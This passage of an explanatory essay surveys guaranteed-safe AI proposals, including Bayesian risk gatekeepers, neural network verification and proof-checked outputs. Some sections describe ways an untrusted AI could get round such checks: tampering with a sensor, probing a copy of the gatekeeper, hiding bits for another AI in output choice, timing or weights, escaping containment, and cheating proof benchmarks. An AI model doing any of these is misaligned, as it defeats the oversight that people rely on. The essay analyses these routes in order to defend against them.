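For the three theories about the patient, α = 0.05 and α = 0.005 select the same sets as the two cutoffs did. If each theory had a prior weight of 1/3, the bound of 0.02 from α = 0.05 would hold with a probability of about 85%, and the bound of 0.9 from α = 0.005 with about 98.5%. Lowering α therefore makes the bound more likely to hold but less useful.

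### How much prior weight does the truth have?

A prior weight of 1/3 is very generous. Bengio's essay suggests a prior proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of a theory's description in bits. A theory with a 100-bit description, about the length of a 12-letter word, would get a weight of roughly 10^(−30). To be 95% confident in the bound, the gatekeeper would need an α of about 4 × 10^(−32), and almost any theory that predicts disaster could then lead it to block an action.

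Bengio points out that an AI can describe known theories much more briefly by citing their place in an encyclopedia. An index of a million theories needs only 20 bits per entry. Even so, α would have to be below about 5 × 10^(−8), so a theory with a posterior weight of one in ten million would still have to be considered. Because nobody knows the true theory's prior weight in advance, engineers would also have to choose a lower limit for it and defend their choice.

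If the true theory has no prior weight, the posterior may never converge, however much data is collected. The oracle paper gives the example of a fair coin when the only theories considered are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior puts almost all its weight on one theory, later puts almost all of it on the other, and switches between them infinitely often.

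The assumption about harm is demanding too. Bengio and colleagues need some process that produces data about harm, though not a formal definition of it, and they leave building that process to future work. They also show how such data can mislead. Suppose that under one theory, harm occurs when the patient's blood sugar is really too low, and under another, it occurs when the sensor records that it is. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so the data can't change their relative weights. If an AI makes the sensor report normal values during a dangerous low, the new data favour the second theory, and the AI's tampering looks harmless.

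A low α helps here because both theories stay in the set as long as the sensor has never failed. If tampering counts as harm under the theory about real blood sugar, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data may exclude the correct theory from the set.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the oracle paper, accepts the paper's main results. The harder problem is finding out whether their assumptions hold for a particular AI, because a gatekeeper that no longer considers the true theory can produce estimates just as confident as those of one that does.

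### Slot machines that explode

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tried their rules on a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten visible features that are either present or absent. Ten hidden settings determine which of these features increase the average payout, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible theories, which all start with equal weight. The player has up to 25 turns and prefers machines it expects to pay well. But if a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the game imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

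Before each turn, a gatekeeper removes every machine whose estimated probability of exploding is above a set limit. The researchers compared several gatekeepers over 10,000 games. One of them used the true theory, which a real gatekeeper would not know. With a low enough limit, it prevented nearly all explosions, but with a limit of 0.1 per turn, it allowed many. If every turn carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is about 93%, so a limit on single actions can be far too lenient for a series of them. Keeping the total risk over 25 turns below 1% would require a limit of about 0.0004 per turn.

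The performance of the gatekeeper that used the worst theory in the set depended strongly on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and the player earned little. With α near 1, it rejected very little and explosions were common. In between, it did about as well as a gatekeeper that averaged over all the theories. For some settings it had more explosions and lower earnings than the averaging one, and for others it had fewer explosions and higher earnings.

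The theorem also guarantees very little for most of these settings. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. At α = 0.0001, it guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of just under 90%. With a larger α, the gatekeeper's figure was still at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a true risk of 0.5, the gatekeeper usually underestimated the danger when α was large. Its good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

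The experiment shows that the trade-off in the pump example also occurs over thousands of games. It can't show whether the assumptions hold outside the game, because the true theory was on the list by design and a computer can easily update 1,024 weights exactly.

### What if the network misses a theory?

Nobody can list every plausible theory of a human body, let alone of a society, so Bengio wants to train a neural network to estimate the posterior over theories. Small errors in the probabilities it assigns worry him least, because one can measure and allow for them. If the network gives a false theory too much probability, the AI becomes overcautious. It is dangerous for the network to give almost no probability to a theory that deserves a lot.

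If the network misses the hormone deficiency, it divides the weight between the other two theories. The average falls from 0.011 to about 0.002, and the worst remaining theory gives 0.02 however low the cutoff is. Sampling more theories from the network is unlikely to expose the mistake, because it almost never produces the missing one.

Bengio proposes searching more widely during training than the network's own estimates would suggest. He also wants the AI to read the scientific literature, so that it considers every theory people have written down and keeps those that fit the data. If this worked, the network would miss only theories that people have missed too. That would help with the pump, because endocrinologists know about hormone deficiencies, but it would help less against an AI that invents a new way to cause harm.

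He expects the estimate to converge on an exact upper bound on the risk as computing power increases. This guarantee is asymptotic and falls below the V8 threshold. The oracle paper lists two more unsolved problems: the gatekeeper has to search for the worst plausible theory before each action the AI proposes, and a complete theory may be too large to use in that search.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

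A neural network meant to approximate an exact posterior could also understate danger because, unlike the posterior, it might have goals of its own. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio proposed using "Scientist AIs", which try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, as monitors and guardrails for AI agents. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if developers can make an AI honest, they can make it safe.

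LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio is scientific director, published a detailed version of this design in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, the Predictor, that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from things that people have said. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the Predictor would have to estimate from all the evidence whether the claim is true. This should keep it from simply imitating people, including their lies and their wish to survive. The paper specifies what this separation must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

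Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. The Predictor can learn that publishing a price forecast moves the market, but training doesn't favour forecasts that move the market in any particular direction. The designers put any goals into separate code that people can audit. That code includes a guardrail, which compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none.

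This guardrail is less cautious than the rule in Bengio's 2024 essay because it uses the Predictor's probability of harm, which averages over theories. For the pump, that average would be 0.011, while the worst theory gives 0.9. Operators can compensate with a stricter limit, but they would have to set it with such cases in mind. The design also assumes that staying silent is the safe choice. Bengio and Richardson's team acknowledge that situations where it isn't, such as when a patient needs insulin, require a separate analysis.

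Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The theorem is

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If all possible Predictors are grouped so that those in each group are similarly far from the exact posterior, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, with each Predictor weighted by how likely it is to occur at random before training. C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

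The case for a small R is that serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot can damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves about 100 messages to each. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). The paper says this is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

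Errors of this kind probably wouldn't be independent. A Predictor that underestimates how much isolation harms people could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a broad error would tend to make the Predictor less accurate overall and so put it in a different group. But R is the largest share in any group, so it is small only if the error is rare at every level of accuracy that training passes through.

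The argument for a small C is that training should not favour dangerous Predictors if it never rewards consequences. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than deriving it from the training method. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Untrained networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't draw a large random sample of accurate networks and count the dangerous ones. The paper suggests looking for dangerous Predictors of similar accuracy. This search could refute the claim that R is small if it found many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim.

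The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, not by what happens in the real world. If the data contain no sign of a hormone deficiency, even a perfectly honest Predictor will call the dose safe. The authors explicitly exclude harm from such honest mistakes. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor with checks that are at least partly independent of it, which could catch some of these mistakes.

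### Certificates against many theories

Someone who wants a certificate can object that a neural estimate gives an auditor nothing to check. If the network outputs 0.002 for the pump, the auditor can't tell whether the deficiency is very unlikely or the network has missed it.

Bengio's side can answer that a proof against one fixed model leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose engineers prove that the dose has at most a 0.0001 probability of causing harm if the patient responds normally to insulin. The proof is correct, but there is a 10% chance that the patient doesn't respond normally. Averaged over all three theories, the risk is about 109 times the proven limit.

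Dalrymple can meet this objection by proving the bound for a whole set of models, as he already wants to do under Knightian uncertainty. For the three theories, the certified bound would then be 0.9. To get a more useful bound, he would have to leave out the deficiency theory or give it a weight. Either way, he would need a reason to think that theory unlikely, and the certificate doesn't provide one.

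Bengio's programme can meet the demand for a certificate when the theories are few and explicit. A posterior weight depends only on the prior and on how well each theory predicts the data, so a checker can recalculate it. This seems feasible for a pump with a few hundred audited theories. A longer list might be manageable with branch and bound, which rules out theories in groups. If the theories that involve some unknown disease have a combined weight below one in a million, no single theory in the group can add more than that to the risk, and the checker can discard the whole group if the risk limit is higher.

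Bengio writes that proving that no plausible theory predicts serious harm would be "even better" than searching for such a theory and failing to find one, and he credits Dalrymple with the proof approach. The two programmes are therefore compatible in principle, but they diverge in practice when the theories are in natural language and only a neural network can weigh them. Nobody knows how to certify such a network's posterior, and LawZero's claims about the Predictor's accuracy apply only as data and computing power grow indefinitely. In such cases, Dalrymple would have to do without a guarantee, whereas Bengio would accept an estimate and set a cautious limit.

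Neither side can prove that the truth is among the theories it considers. Bengio has to assume that the true theory has some prior weight, and Dalrymple has to assume that his set of models includes everything the real system can do. A set of models can be easier to defend when it rests on a physical limit, such as the width of a pipe, while weighted theories are easier to defend when there is no such limit but plenty of data.

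### Is a guarantee below certainty worth having?

Andrew Dickson's post on the limits of formal verification led to an exchange about how strong a guarantee needs to be. Dickson wrote that most advocates of GS AI aren't talking about estimates and expect proofs that effectively guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that this was inaccurate and unfair. The specification can itself contain a probability, such as Dalrymple's limit of 1 in 10,000, and the aim is to bound the probability of failure. He added that a verifier doesn't have to produce a formal proof and could instead compute the bound with a method whose rate of convergence is known.

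The oracle paper's theorem for independent data doesn't meet that condition, because it gives no convergence rate. The theorem for dependent data needs no rate if the posterior is exact, but a neural network only approximates the posterior. Martínez Suñé is right that GS AI doesn't promise zero failures, though his standard would exclude much of what Bengio currently proposes.

Dickson replied that Tegmark and Omohundro hardly mention probability and want no one to run an AI unless it provably obeys its requirements. He acknowledged that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss probabilities at length, but argued that their most interesting goals would still need near-certainty. If one failure could be a catastrophe and somebody is trying to cause it, a bound of 1% isn't very reassuring. He asked for an example of a guarantee well below 100% that would still be worth having against a serious AI threat.

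How bad a 1% risk is depends partly on where it comes from. If each of 100 doses independently had a 1.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm at some point would be about 67%. With the three theories about the patient, that chance is only about 10%, assuming that the doses are independent under each theory. Much of the risk comes from the possibility that this patient has the deficiency, and more doses don't make that more likely. A Bayesian bound of 1% can therefore be more useful over many actions than it sounds. But if the 1% is the chance that a powerful AI will escape at the first opportunity, Dickson's objection still applies.

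The difference between an estimate and a guarantee also matters against attackers. A gatekeeper that assesses each action separately is better than a test that averages over typical inputs, since an attacker can't avoid the assessment by choosing an unusual action. However, an AI might learn which actions the gatekeeper misjudges. If the gatekeeper misses one dangerous plan in a million and the AI can try ten million independent dangerous plans on a copy of it, about ten will pass. The oracle paper lists this kind of attack among its open problems. A certificate would prevent it for every danger that the model and specification cover.

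Dickson also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much work as one close to 100%, because both would require very detailed simulations of the physical world. The water tank is a counterexample, because a more cautious limit on how often the water rises still gave a bound, though a looser one. Engineers can start with a crude model of the tank and improve the guarantee as they learn more. Dickson is probably right about a new virus in a human body, because nobody can yet justify even a crude limit on what it might do.

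## Should the proof cover the AI system or only what it produces?

Proponents of GS AI also differ on what the guarantee should cover. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the simplest guarantee as a proof that "the AI system (or its output)" satisfies the specification. The choice between the two matters a lot because it is usually much easier to prove something about a schedule an AI wrote than about the AI itself.

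Suppose a neural network recommends the doses for an insulin pump. Engineers could try to prove three different theorems.

| Object of the proof | Example theorem | When engineers need a new proof |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | For every blood sugar reading below 80 mg/dL, the network recommends no insulin. | Whenever training changes the network |
| The complete pump | Whatever the network recommends, the modelled patient's blood sugar never falls below 70 mg/dL. | Whenever they change a part that the proof relies on |
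| A single output | Tonight's dosing plan keeps the modelled patient's blood sugar above 70 mg/dL until 7 a.m. | For every new plan |

The theorem about the network can be proved without a model of the patient, but it doesn't help a patient for whom 80 is too low. The theorem about the pump can be true even if the network is bad, as long as another part blocks its bad recommendations. The theorem about tonight's plan doesn't cover tomorrow's plan.

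### Bounding a network with two neurons

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set during training and adds up the results. In a very common design called ReLU, the neuron passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

For example, a network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, that represents how far a patient's blood sugar is from its target. One neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. Its engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

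Bound propagation does this by sending the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The simplest version bounds each neuron's output separately. Since x is between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the theorem because it doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, which means they can't both output 1.

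A better version keeps x in the formulas. If z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The first neuron's output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's at most (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the theorem.

The verifier could also have split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and y equals x. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and y equals −x. Either way, y is at most 1. But 50 neurons that can each be on or off may produce 2^50 cases, about 10^15. Good verifiers therefore use straight lines to handle most inputs together and split the problem only where the lines are too loose.

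### What network verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in an annual competition for such verifiers work this way. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

One set of verification problems concerns 45 neural networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set in training). When researchers first tried to verify these networks, checking a single property could take days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems in the set, in under two minutes each.

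α,β-CROWN also proved all 194 properties in a set that includes networks with up to 37 million parameters. These networks do jobs inside computer systems, such as predicting where a database stores a record. A typical property is that the prediction error stays within a limit, or that a larger input leads to a larger prediction.

A large range of possible inputs, like a large network, clearly makes bounds harder to prove. The networks in that set have at most 308 inputs. Two image classifiers in another set have fewer than 4 million parameters but 3,072 inputs, and the winner settled only 160 of 200 problems about them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second set's designers had removed the easiest images.

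Proofs about image classifiers usually show that the classification stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. Developers can train networks to make this easier to prove, but these networks often classify fewer images correctly. One such network in the competition classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.0% of them, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

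In part of one set of problems about chatbots, a small network has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns the question into a list of numbers, and the small network should give the same answer for every list in a box that contains many rewordings of the question. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems in the full set, and 662 of the properties were false. Where the property was true, the proof covered a network with about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model in front of it or any rewording outside the box.

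GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 4,700 times as many as a network with 37 million. Faster verifiers may reduce that difference, but people would still have to specify what to prove. "The prediction error stays below 100" is easy to state formally, but nobody has a formula for "the chatbot never gives harmful advice".

The results also require more trust than a proof certificate does. Tools had to produce any counterexample they claimed to have found, but they didn't have to supply a proof when they claimed to have proved a property. Ladner and colleagues call requiring one a longer-term goal. Until then, anyone relying on such a claim has to trust the verifier's code. The tool in fourth place gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a counterexample. The runner-up gave none, although its developers had created it in two months with the AI programming tool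 Claude Code. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Bound propagation doesn't require anyone to know how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first applying mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to reverse engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can understand.

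They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has a single layer and about 8,300 parameters. There are only 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves the network's accuracy, which was 99.92% on average. But it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

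The researchers found that the networks use a simple method. A transformer assigns an amount of attention to each number it reads. These networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, so 40 gets far more than 35. They then copy the number with the most attention. A proof that uses part of this explanation has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and can cover the rest by inference from those.

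| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it proves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation of the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third reduces the computation further, but by a much smaller factor, and weakens the guarantee by another 25 points. Some proofs that relied on even simpler descriptions guaranteed almost nothing.

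The networks' accuracy is the same in every row, so the loss comes from the proofs. Parts of each network don't fit the explanation and look like noise. For example, the networks' attention also depends slightly on the order of the four numbers. When the researchers removed this effect, average accuracy hardly changed. But a proof must cover the worst that each unexplained part could do, and the worst combination of all such parts. If 100 parts each add or subtract 0.1 at random, the total error is typically about 1, but the worst case is 10. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained errors a key obstacle, and a large language model has far more parts where it can happen.

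These theorems are also about average accuracy, so they don't protect against an attacker who chooses the input.

Compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations of networks than for certification. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, treats them as such a test. An explanation that leaves out something important leads to a worse bound or a longer proof. This is a stricter test than asking whether the explanation sounds right, even if the bound is too weak to certify anything.

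### Replacing the network with code

If people know what algorithm a network has learned, they can write it as an ordinary program and run that instead of the network. Dalrymple and colleagues attribute this plan to Tegmark and Omohundro, and cite 2024 work by Michaud and colleagues on automating it. An AI tool would extract the network's algorithm as code, and a verifier would then prove the code correct.

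The program for finding the largest of four numbers is a single line, and a beginner could prove it correct. It is also more accurate than the networks, which on average get about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong. Because the program replaces the network, nobody has to prove that the two behave alike, and the noise that spoiled the compact proofs is no longer a problem.

This works because "return the largest number" is both a short algorithm and a clear specification. Recognising a pedestrian has no short algorithm or clear specification. If a tool extracted a million lines of code from a neural network that processes camera images, the code might be as hard to understand as the network, and there would still be no definition of a pedestrian to verify it against. The plan therefore suits networks that have learned something people could have programmed if they had thought of it.

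Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss extracting an understandable policy from a network and proving directly that the policy is safe. They consider this an alternative to GS AI because it doesn't use a world model separate from the policy. The distinction is narrow, since W5 on their own scale has no world model either. In many fields, they expect an understandable world model to be easier to create than an understandable policy. Their example is chess, where the rules fit on a page but a policy that plays well is much more complicated. They say it is an empirical question which is easier in a particular field.

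### Specifying the car instead of its camera

Seshia and his co-authors suggest a way to specify safety without defining a pedestrian. In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary, they argue that people can often specify safety for a complete system even when they can't say what it would mean for one of its components to be correct. For example, the requirement that a car not hit anything is a statement about positions and speeds, which engineers know how to write down.

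They can then work backwards to find what the camera network has to do. The car in the earlier braking example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. If its camera takes one picture every second, the car covers 20 metres between pictures. If the network reports every obstacle between 40 and 60 metres ahead, the car can always brake in time, because every stationary obstacle in its path will be in that zone in at least one picture.

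This requirement is much weaker than correct recognition. The network can meet it even if it confuses a cyclist with a pedestrian, misses everything more than 60 metres away, and reports obstacles that don't exist, although a car that kept braking for false obstacles wouldn't be very useful. Seshia and his co-authors want tools to derive such requirements automatically, so that engineers can verify a system part by part without first writing a specification for each one.

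The difficulty is now smaller, but it remains. Somebody still has to show that the network reports obstacles in that zone, and a picture of an obstacle is as hard to define as a picture of a pedestrian. One option is to estimate the failure rate from tests, but then the guarantee for the car depends on those tests. Another is to add a radar. If the camera and the radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss only one obstacle in a million. But snow can cover both sensors at once, so their failures may not be independent, which would make the calculation wrong.

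Seshia's argument is strongest when the proof assumes nothing about the network, as in the theorem about the complete pump. Safety then depends only on a simple limiter that the engineers can verify. This isn't possible if the network is the system's only source of information about the danger.

For small systems, a verifier can check an AI controller together with a model of what it controls. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of networks that each combine a controller, such a model, and a neural certificate that must be valid throughout a bounded range of states. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, which involve systems with two to six variables, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six.

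### When the system includes a person

Russell's idea of provably beneficial AI extends the system further, to include the person the AI is supposed to help. Dalrymple and colleagues explain it with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which describes the relationship as a game in which the person and the AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The AI therefore has to watch, ask and accept corrections. The theorem would be that an AI playing this game benefits the person.

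Suppose an AI is considering whether to sell some of its user's shares. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the user would welcome the sale, which would be worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that the user would hate it, which would be worth −20. Selling without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the AI asks first and the user always answers correctly, it sells only when the user wants it to, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. Even after subtracting 1 point for the user's time, asking is worth 7 points, so the AI has a reason to ask permission without being programmed to do so.

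But suppose the user misunderstands the question 30% of the time and gives the wrong answer. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 3.4 points, which is less than 4, so the AI sells the shares without asking. If its figures are right, this is still best for the user on average. If it has merely overestimated how often people misunderstand questions, it fails to ask a user who would have stopped it.

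The proof therefore depends on a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data about behaviour, even in infinite amounts, fit several different sets of preferences, and that many learning methods are very sensitive to wrong assumptions in this model. Such a model is much harder to justify than the model of brakes needed for a theorem about a car, but Russell's theorem is the only one of these that is directly about whether the AI does people any good.

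### Ammann and Omohundro would check the output

In her response to critics, Ammann says that GS AI doesn't seek guarantees about large AI models. Critics often assume that it means proving theorems about large language models. Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody can reason about the weights of such models, and Ammann largely agrees. A world model might contain small neural networks, but nothing close to the size of the models that worry people.

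Omohundro takes the same view. He thinks researchers have done good work on proving things about simpler networks, but he doesn't expect such proofs to be practical for transformers as large as today's. His gatekeeper would therefore check only the proof that comes with each solution, not how the language model found the solution.

This is compatible with the joint paper, where a guaranteed safe system consists of an AI agent and other software and hardware. The engineers prove once that the gatekeeper lets nothing through without a valid proof, and the AI then has to supply a new proof for each output. Both proofs assume that the AI can affect the world only through its outputs. An AI that breaks out of its computer while searching for a solution bypasses the gatekeeper, so this approach also needs containment.

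Checking only what an AI system produces can still require verifying a neural network. In Dalrymple's workflow, nobody has to understand the large AI, but its output is a controller that may itself be a small neural network, which would then need to be verified. If the controller makes 100 decisions a second, proving each one safe separately would leave 10 milliseconds per proof, whereas a single theorem about the controller would cover them all.

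Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum have proposed self-proving models, a middle option between proving something about a model and proving something about its output. Developers train such a model to prove to a fixed verifier that its answers are correct. Suppose someone asks for the greatest common divisor of 63 and 36. The model answers 9 and adds that 9 = 2 × 36 − 63. The verifier checks that 9 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 63 and 36 must also divide 2 × 36 − 63, so no common divisor can be larger than 9.

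In more complicated cases, the verifier can ask the model random questions. If a wrong answer has at most a 50% chance of passing each question, its chance of passing 20 is less than one in a million, however capable the model is.

The first guarantee is that no model can make the verifier accept a wrong answer on any input, except with that tiny probability. The second concerns how often the model proves a correct answer, which is an average over typical inputs that developers can measure. If the rate is 95%, users get no accepted answer for the other 5%, which is inconvenient but doesn't mislead them. The method can only show that an answer is correct, and whether it is also safe depends on what the verifier was designed to check.

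### An untrusted producer can choose among valid answers

Even if every output comes with a correct proof, a hostile AI can still choose which of the permitted outputs to deliver. Suppose a specification allows a billion different programs, and 1,000 of them have a weakness that the specification doesn't mention. An AI that picked at random would deliver a weak program once in a million times, but a hostile AI could deliver one every time, and the proof would still be correct. It could also use its choice of program to send a hidden message of about 30 bits, which might be enough to tell another AI when to act.

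Ammann replies that the AI should have to prove that its solution is unique as well as correct. It can then only give the one correct answer or decline to answer, so its choice conveys a single bit of information, as much as one yes or no.

The AI can send this bit once per problem, so over 1,000 problems it could still send 1,000 bits through its choice of which to decline. It could send more through its timing. If an answer can arrive in any of 1,024 seconds, the AI's choice of second conveys another 10 bits, so the gatekeeper should hold every answer until a fixed time. The AI can also do harm by declining just when people need an answer most, so they should have a backup.

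Uniqueness doesn't correct a bad specification either. If people ask for the cheapest delivery schedule and forget to mention hospitals, the one cheapest schedule may leave them without medicine. But a specification with a few mistakes is much less dangerous when only one output meets it, because the AI can't search for the most harmful of several.

Where requiring a unique answer is too demanding, Ammann suggests limiting the entropy of the AI's choice, which is roughly the number of bits it can convey. For example, a gatekeeper could draw a random checksum that only about 1,000 of the billion programs match, and reject the rest. The AI's choice then conveys about 10 bits instead of 30. The expected number of weak programs that match is 0.001, so at least 99.9% of the time the AI has no weak program to deliver.

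That protects people only if weak programs are rare. If one valid program in 100 were weak, about 10 of the 1,000 would be weak, and the AI could pick one of them. The gatekeeper must also remove comments and standardise names before it computes the checksum. Otherwise the AI could take a weak program and keep changing a comment until the checksum matched.

### Which problems have only one answer?

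A unique answer is realistic for problems with a yes-or-no or exact numerical answer, such as determining whether a given design can overload a power line or finding the lowest cost at which a grid can meet demand. The gatekeeper discards the proofs, so the AI can't convey information through its choice of proof.

Some planning problems also have one best solution. Suppose two power stations must together supply 100 megawatts, and that supplying x megawatts from the first and y from the second costs x² and 3y² respectively. The total cost is lowest only at x = 75 and y = 25. But if the gatekeeper accepts any x within half a megawatt of the optimum, and the AI can report x to three decimal places, there are about 1,000 acceptable answers, and the AI's choice among them can again carry about 10 bits of information. The specification therefore needs a rule for rounding the result. It also needs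 a rule for ties, since two identical stations with a fixed price per megawatt could share the load in any proportion at the same cost.

Uniqueness is much less realistic for a neural controller, even though ARIA's call for proposals asked for it. The neurons in a layer of 20 can be put in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18, without changing what the network computes, so the order alone can convey 61 bits. A gatekeeper can sort the neurons, but it can't easily remove the freedom in the weights. If the last binary digit of each of a million weights doesn't affect whether the controller meets its specification, the AI can hide a million bits there, enough for a small program. To make the controller unique, the specification would have to determine every weight exactly.

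Ordinary software has the same problem. Even if a specification determines the output for every input, infinitely many programs can meet it, and they differ in speed and memory use. One could ask for the shortest such program, but proving that no shorter one exists is usually hopeless.

One critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work dangerous AI systems could still do if people used them only where they could verify that an answer was both correct and unique. The fraction is probably small, because most things people pay for, including software, designs and medicines, have many good versions. For those, the gatekeeper has to leave the AI some choice, so safety depends on how much the specification excludes.

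## How far does verifying individual components go?

An AI's output is easiest to verify when it is a program, because what a program does follows from its code and the rules of the machine that runs it. Efforts to verify individual components therefore start with programs, and most supporters of this approach expect AI to do the bulk of the proving.

Tegmark's recent work belongs to this programme. In a talk in November 2025, he proposed that people stop planning to deploy their most powerful neural networks and instead use them to write verified software, which he calls vericoding. A person writes a formal specification, an AI writes the program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker confirms the proof. Tegmark said that if Yoshua Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the code and then verify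 it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer.

Others work on related problems. Ammann recommends the nonprofit Atlas Computing's research agenda for inferring formal specifications from old code and its tests, and for giving people better tools to work with specifications. Quinn Dougherty and Ronak Mehta turned thousands of programming exercises into formal specifications that AI systems can practise on. Some GS AI researchers have started companies. Christian Szegedy, a core author of the joint paper, founded Math Inc., and Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on the compact proofs about small transformers, founded the verification company Theorem. ARIA now lists software verification and hardware security among the applications of its Safeguarded AI programme.

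### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The seL4 microkernel shows both the value of a verified component and why so few exist. When its developers finished the original proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof had about 200,000, or 23 for every line of code. The whole effort took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into the proof and the rest into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. At 20 person-years per 8,700 lines, a system with 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

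DARPA's HACMS project found that engineers could benefit from such proofs without the work of verifying all of a vehicle's software. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The engineers used seL4 to divide an onboard computer into compartments, so that software in one compartment could affect another only through connections they had allowed. Old, unverified software could then keep running in its own compartment.

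Professional hackers tested the result. At the start of the project, they could have taken over the helicopter fairly easily. After the changes, the engineers gave them control of a compartment that the helicopter doesn't need for flying, such as the one for the camera, and the hackers failed to break into the rest of the system in the six weeks they were given.

Six weeks of failed attacks can't show that no attack exists. The proof is a stronger reason for confidence, but it covers only the kernel, and therefore the separation between compartments. It doesn't cover faulty hardware, a jammed radio, bugs in the camera software or an authorised operator who orders the helicopter to fly into a hillside. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs, which is more than the experiment showed. It showed that a proof about a small component can limit the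 damage from bugs in large ones.

### Having an AI write the code and the proof

If AI can write the proofs, the 23,000 person-years may no longer matter. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how close AI models were to doing this. The team, which included Tegmark and Dougherty, collected 12,504 formal specifications from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and math library documentation, and used AI to translate many of them between three languages for verified programming.

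One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits with the lowest digit first. The specification requires that if both inputs contain only zeros and ones, the output does too, and that the output's value is the sum of the inputs' values. For [1, 1] and [1], which stand for 3 and 1, a correct output is [0, 0, 1], which stands for 4. The AI receives the specification without an explanation in English. It has to write the function and everything the verifier needs to confirm that it is correct.

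A script then checks whether the AI has cheated, for example by adding a false assumption, from which the verifier could prove anything, or by weakening the specification until every program meets it. If the script finds nothing, the verifier checks the file. If the verifier reports an error, the AI receives the message and tries again. It gets five attempts for most tasks.

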